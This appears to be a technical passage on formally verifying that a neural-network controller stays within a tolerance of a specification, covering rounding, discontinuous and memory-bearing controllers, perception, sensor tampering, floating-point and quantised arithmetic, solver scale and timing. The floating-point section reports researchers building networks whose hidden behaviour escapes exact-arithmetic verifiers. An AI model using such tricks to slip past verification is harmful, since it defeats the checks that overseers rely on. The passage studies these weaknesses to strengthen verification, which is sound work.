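This definition replaces the formula in the York group's inequality with a second network and leaves out the events around the calculation. It compares the two networks on the same input, unlike the (L, ε)-conformance of Habeeb and colleagues.

The Segway network provides a small example. If we round its five trained numbers to two decimal places, the new network computes

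hidden = max(0, 1.23 × error + 0.13 × change + 0.13)

output = max(0, 0.74 × hidden − 0.11)

For inputs between 0 and 1, the rounded network's output differs from the original's by at most about 0.007, when both inputs are 1. The original was within 0.0204 of the formula with P = 0.88 and D = 0.1, so the rounded network must be within about 0.027. It is actually within 0.018, slightly closer than the original, because some of the rounding errors happen to cancel training errors. Rounding to one decimal place lowers the output for two inputs of 1 from 0.999 to 0.880, and this difference of 0.119 exceeds the York group's tolerance of 0.085.

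For large networks, the obvious way to bound the difference works badly. Both Segway networks have outputs between 0 and about 1, and from this alone we could conclude only that they differ by at most 1. It is better to follow the difference between matching nodes through the layers. The two hidden nodes compute

1.22838 × error + 0.132874 × change + 0.125424

1.23 × error + 0.13 × change + 0.13

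and subtracting the second line from the first gives a result between −0.0062 and −0.0017 for all inputs in the range. If we carry this difference through the output node, along with the small changes in that node's weight and bias, the outputs can differ by at most 0.008. The true maximum is 0.007. ReLU cannot make the difference larger, because two numbers are never further apart after max(0, x) than before. This approach needs networks with matching nodes, so it suits rounding and light retraining better than a comparison of two networks with different layers.

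When two networks choose between actions, the engineer should check whether both give the highest score to the same action, because their outputs can be ε-close and still lead to different choices. Suppose the old network scores braking at 0.50 and keeping speed at 0.49, and the new one scores them at 0.48 and 0.49. No score has changed by more than 0.02, but the old network brakes and the new one keeps its speed.

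The table compares the definitions. "Events" means that the relation compares discrete events by name, and "refusals" means that it detects a system that stops when it should continue.

| Definition | What may vary | Events compared? | Refusals compared? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conf(ε) | Output values | Yes | Yes | Proof |
| (τ, ε)-closeness | Values and times | No, at most the number of jumps | No | Test |
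| Version for hybrid input/output automata | Values and times | Yes | No | Test |
| Skorokhod distance | Values and times, in the same order | No | No | Test |
| Probabilistic conformance | Probability of satisfying a property | No | No | Statistical test |
| (ε, δ)-conformance | Distance between runs, with a small probability of exceeding it | No | No | Statistical test |
| Approximate refinement in Event-B | Values of variables | Yes | Not by default | Proof |
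| ε-closeness of two networks | Output values | No | No | Proof |

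## Which controllers and failures does the tolerance not cover?

The Segway's angle controller suits the York method unusually well because it has a linear formula, no memory and two inputs, and a tiny network can replace it. Many other controllers lack at least one of these advantages, and some failures never show up in a comparison of outputs.

### Controllers that jump

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when the radiation dose exceeds one threshold and halts when it exceeds a higher one. Its speed therefore drops abruptly at each threshold, and a ReLU network cannot closely approximate such a drop.

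To see why, suppose S outputs 0 for readings below 0.5 and 1 for all others, and N conforms to S within ε. For readings just below 0.5, N outputs at most ε. A ReLU network is continuous, because it only multiplies by constants, adds, and takes maximums. Its outputs just below 0.5 therefore approach its output at 0.5, which must also be at most ε. But S outputs 1 at 0.5, so N must output at least 1 − ε there. Together,

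1 − ε ≤ N(0.5) ≤ ε

so ε must be at least 0.5. The same argument for a step of height h gives ε ≥ h/2. If the step is higher than 2ε, no continuous network conforms, however large it is and however long the engineer trains it.

The theorem that Attala and colleagues use with Marabou requires S to be monotonic. A step is monotonic, so the theorem doesn't exclude specifications with a step, but the queries fail. In the cell with the switch, S takes both 0 and 1, so with a tolerance of 0.085, N would have to stay above 0.915 and below 0.085 at once. Marabou will keep returning counterexamples near 0.5, and an engineer who doesn't recognise the cause could go on retraining indefinitely.

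A network can get close to a step with a steep ramp. For instance,

N(x) = max(0, 100x − 49.5) − max(0, 100x − 50.5)

rises from 0 to 1 between 0.495 and 0.505. It differs from S by more than 0.085 only in a strip about 0.008 wide. If N's output never changes by more than K times the change in its input, the strip is at least (h − 2ε)/K wide, because N has to climb from ε to h − ε inside it.

If an engineer leaves this strip out of the proof, the network may output anything there, even 50. Requiring an output between −ε and 1 + ε in the strip is better, and Marabou can check this with fixed bounds.

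This works if the values in between are harmless, as they probably are for a robot that is slowing down. It fails for a robot that must steer −30 degrees around obstacles on one side of its path and 30 degrees around those on the other. A continuous network that outputs −30 for some positions and 30 for others also outputs 0 for some position in between, where the robot drives into the obstacle. Letting S choose either direction within a strip doesn't help, because N's output still has to cross 0 somewhere.

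The robot may also stay in the strip for a long time. A thermostat, for example, may spend most of its time in the strip because it holds the temperature near its switching point.

The safest remedy is to keep the switch in conventional software and train a separate network for each branch. The software picks the branch from the sensor reading, so each network only has to match a continuous formula. The Segway already works this way, because the main program checks the tilt limit itself.

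### Controllers that remember

The inspection robot also has a memory. Once it has halted, it stays halted even if the dose falls again. A more common kind of memory is an integral term, which adds up past errors so that the controller can correct a steady lean:

output = P × error + D × change + I × sum of errors

Suppose P is 0.88, I is 0.1, and the error stays at 0.2. In the first cycle S outputs 0.176 + 0.020 = 0.196. By the tenth, the sum has reached 2, and S outputs 0.176 + 0.200 = 0.376. A feed-forward network whose only inputs are the error and its change gives the same output in both cycles. The closest it can get to both values is 0.286, which is off by 0.09 each time and so exceeds the York tolerance of 0.085. The gap grows as the sum does.

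With an integral term, a proof about one cycle therefore no longer covers the endless loop.

The engineer can fix this by having conventional software store the sum and pass it to the network as a third input. S is then memoryless again, and its formula is still linear. Daggitt does the same with the previous sensor reading for the car in the crosswind. The software has to cap the sum because its range must be bounded. The third input also multiplies the number of cells.

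A recurrent network updates its own memory, so its errors enter that memory too. Suppose S keeps a fraction λ of its stored value in each cycle and adds something that depends on the new input. If N's update is always within ε of S's for the same stored value and input, the gap between the two memories obeys

next gap ≤ λ × gap + ε

With λ = 0.9, the gap never exceeds 10ε. For a running sum, λ is 1, and the gap can grow by ε in every cycle. For memories that fade, an induction over cycles could replace the one-cycle argument, but it would need a new theorem.

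Attala expected recurrent networks to need more changes to the York model than convolutional networks, the usual type for images. In 2023, Attala also noted that fewer tools could handle recurrent networks. Tools have since improved, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning solver, α,β-CROWN, supports recurrent networks and Transformers.

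### No formula for a pedestrian

The tolerance ε can't be defined for a network N that decides whether a camera image shows a pedestrian, because there is no specification to compare N with. People can label individual images, but nobody has a formula S that gives the right answer for all of them, which is why engineers use a network.

Attala therefore restricts the method to control, calling specifications for recognition networks an open problem and the existing ones "of debatable reliability". The 2025 paper keeps this restriction and leaves image and sound recognition to future work. For perception, Attala suggests ruling out certain behaviours and situations instead of guaranteeing an error bound. For example, an engineer could avoid having to define a pedestrian by requiring that the robot never drives on while a distance sensor detects something within a metre, whatever the camera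 network reports.

Another option is local robustness, where a solver can check that no small change to the pixels of an image labelled by a person changes the network's answer. The result covers only images close to the labelled ones.

Conformance does make sense when a small recognition network replaces a large one, because the large network can then serve as S. But the proof would show only that the two networks' scores are close, including where the large one is wrong.

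### Disturbed and tampered readings

Conformance compares N and S on the same input, but on a real robot, noise, dirt or an attacker may change a reading before it reaches the network. Let x be the true reading and x′ the one that N receives, at most d away. Suppose both lie in the verified range, and the output of S changes by at most L times the change in its input. Then

|N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ |N(x′) − S(x′)| + |S(x′) − S(x)| + |S(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε + Ld + ε

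so the disturbance moves the network's output by at most Ld + 2ε. This is a robustness guarantee for the entire verified range, which local robustness checks around selected images don't provide.

For the angle controller with P = 0.88 and D = 0.1, L is 0.88. At a tolerance of 0.085, a disturbance of 0.02 can change the output by at most 0.0176 + 0.17, or about 0.188. The actual Segway network's output changes by no more than 0.018. The bound is loose because conformance alone would allow a network's output to go from ε below S to ε above it over a tiny change in the input. Proving a tolerance of 0.021 would lower the bound to about 0.06.

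The bound says nothing about readings outside the verified range. A node that outputs zero for all inputs from 0 to 1 may become active at 1.1 and add any amount to the output. The software can prevent this by clipping each reading to the range, so that N's output is within ε of what S would output for the clipped reading. It can also raise an alarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose monitors that detect when sensor data violate the assumptions of an earlier proof, and that reopen the affected claims in the robot's safety argument. (Their paper works out only the design stage of this scheme in detail.)

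The bound also applies to each cycle separately, so it offers little protection against an attacker who makes small changes over many cycles. Suppose someone shifts a robot's position reading by another centimetre in every cycle. After 200 cycles the reading is off by 2 metres, and the robot has moved to compensate. N may have stayed within ε of S throughout, since S would have responded to the false readings too. Detecting the attack would require something to compare the readings with, such as a second sensor.

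### Exact numbers and rounded ones

The York proof assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but the robot's processor rounds the result of almost every operation. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), Marabou, α,β-CROWN and most other solvers also assume exact arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations.

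*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example of how the order of addition can change a result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1. The York model always adds a node's products in the same order, but a graphics processor may not. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular precision or order of operations, and every solver they tested failed to detect it.

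Ordinary rounding is harmless for the Segway network. The network's largest intermediate value is below 1.5, and rounding a number of that size to 32 bits changes it by at most 0.00000006. One cycle involves 13 roundings, including those of the inputs and trained parameters, and together they change the output by less than 0.000001.

Unusual weights can make the error much larger. Suppose someone adds 10,000,000 to the bias of the hidden node and subtracts 7,446,360 from the bias of the output node. These changes cancel in exact arithmetic, so a solver would find the same largest deviation as before, about 0.020. But in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 7 million are 0.5 apart. If the processor rounds after each operation, the network can output only multiples of 0.5, so it is off by at least 0.25 wherever S outputs 0.25.

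Murray similarly altered the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and a formally verified checker that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently when run in 32-bit arithmetic. The same search found none with the original weights.

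To remedy this, Murray calculates a separate bound on the rounding error for all inputs in the region and requires that much extra margin. For conformance, this means proving that the exact network is within ε − ρ of S, where ρ is that bound. Before Murray tightened the bound with measurements of individual models, the extra margin reduced the share of certified images from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent for digits and from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent for small colour photographs. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

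An engineer could instead verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent and a wrong verdict for 3 per cent. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so it is currently more practical to prove the property for exact numbers and add a bound on rounding.

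Rounding also affects counterexamples. The organisers of the 2026 solver competition ran each reported counterexample in a fixed software environment. According to Ladner and colleagues, they accepted a counterexample whose output violated the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, but did not let it overturn another tool's proof. The York group's δ is a hundred times smaller than this allowance, so the verdict may depend on the software when a network's deviation is almost exactly ε.

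### Integer-only controllers

Small robots often lack the hardware for fast floating-point arithmetic. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) describes quantised controllers, which scale each sensor reading to an integer and use only integers from then on. Each layer multiplies and adds integers, applies ReLU, and then rescales and clips the result to a small number of bits.

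Rounding the Segway network's five trained numbers to two decimal places left it within 0.018 of the formula. A quantised version would also round the inputs, the hidden node's result and the output. Rounding each of these to two decimal places would add at most 0.014 to the difference from the formula, so the network would still conform within 0.032. With a coarser format or a deeper network, the difference could exceed the tolerance.

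The engineer should therefore verify the version the robot will run, or bound its distance from the original and add the two tolerances. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) lists existing verifiers for both approaches. Some use the integer structure of a quantised network, while others check whether two networks agree within a tolerance. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that checking linear conditions on a network with a fixed number format is NP-complete, just as it is for exact numbers, so quantisation doesn't make the problem easier in theory.

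### How large can the network be?

The York model allows fully connected ReLU networks of any width and depth, so the practical limit on size comes from the solver. Manino and colleagues say the best solvers can verify robustness for networks of more than a million neurons, but networks of more than a few million are still a challenge.

Memory often limits which networks can be verified. α,β-CROWN calculates bounds on a graphics processor, which must hold the network's weights and large tables of intermediate results. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided this data between two processors. For a network with 4,096 inputs and a hidden layer of 262,144 nodes, peak memory on each processor fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but in deeper networks this method made the bounds much looser. Another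 method, which splits only the stored weights, left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for a large image-recognition network from the 2024 competition.

These sizes don't carry over directly to conformance. A robustness query typically covers a tiny region around one image, where most nodes cannot switch between zero and active. A conformance proof must cover the controller's whole input range, so even a much smaller network may be harder to verify.

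The competition's new input format, VNN-LIB 2.0, should help. Ladner and colleagues report that this version, released in 2026, can express linear arithmetic constraints and properties of several networks at once, which version 1.0 could not. They also report that the tools handled most of the new benchmarks. An engineer can now write "N differs from this linear formula by more than ε" as a single condition in a standard format, and can compare two networks without first merging them.

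### Late outputs

The York relation detects a missing output but not a late one, because traces don't record time.

Late commands can be worse than inaccurate ones. The balancing robot's tilt grows by a fifth in each cycle if uncorrected, but the command −0.9 × tilt corrects it quickly when it arrives on time. If readings wait in a queue and every command reaches the motors two cycles late, a tilt of 1 grows to 1.44, then swings to −2.83 and then to 5.66. The robot falls over even though every command is exactly right for the reading it was computed from and the controller's trace has the correct events in the correct order.

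RoboChart also has a timed semantics, based on tock-CSP, a version of CSP in which an extra event, *tock*, marks the passing of each unit of time. Abeywickrama and colleagues used it to check their inspection robot with FDR. A timed specification could allow at most two *tock* events between the last input and the output. The 2025 form of conformance loosens only the channels that the engineer names, so in principle it could keep such a deadline exact while letting the output value vary.

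Even then, the model contains only the deadline, so someone still has to measure or calculate how long the network takes to run on the robot's processor. This is easier for a feed-forward network than for many programs, because the network performs nearly the same operations in every cycle.

### A faulty specification

A network that conforms closely to a bad controller copies its mistakes. If an engineer enters P as −0.88 instead of 0.88, both S and N drive the Segway away from the direction it is falling.

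Proving a property of S first may not reveal the mistake. The York group's property that both motors run at P times the tilt reading allows any P except zero, so it also holds for −0.88. A property of the motion, such as "the tilt returns to zero", would reveal the wrong sign, but proving it requires a model of the physical robot.

Conformance can also reject a network that is better than S. Suppose S commands −0.1 × tilt, which is too weak to keep the balancing robot upright, and N commands −0.9 × tilt, which is strong enough. Their outputs differ by 0.8 at a tilt of 1, so N fails conformance at any tolerance below 0.8. A network that copies S passes even at a tolerance of zero.
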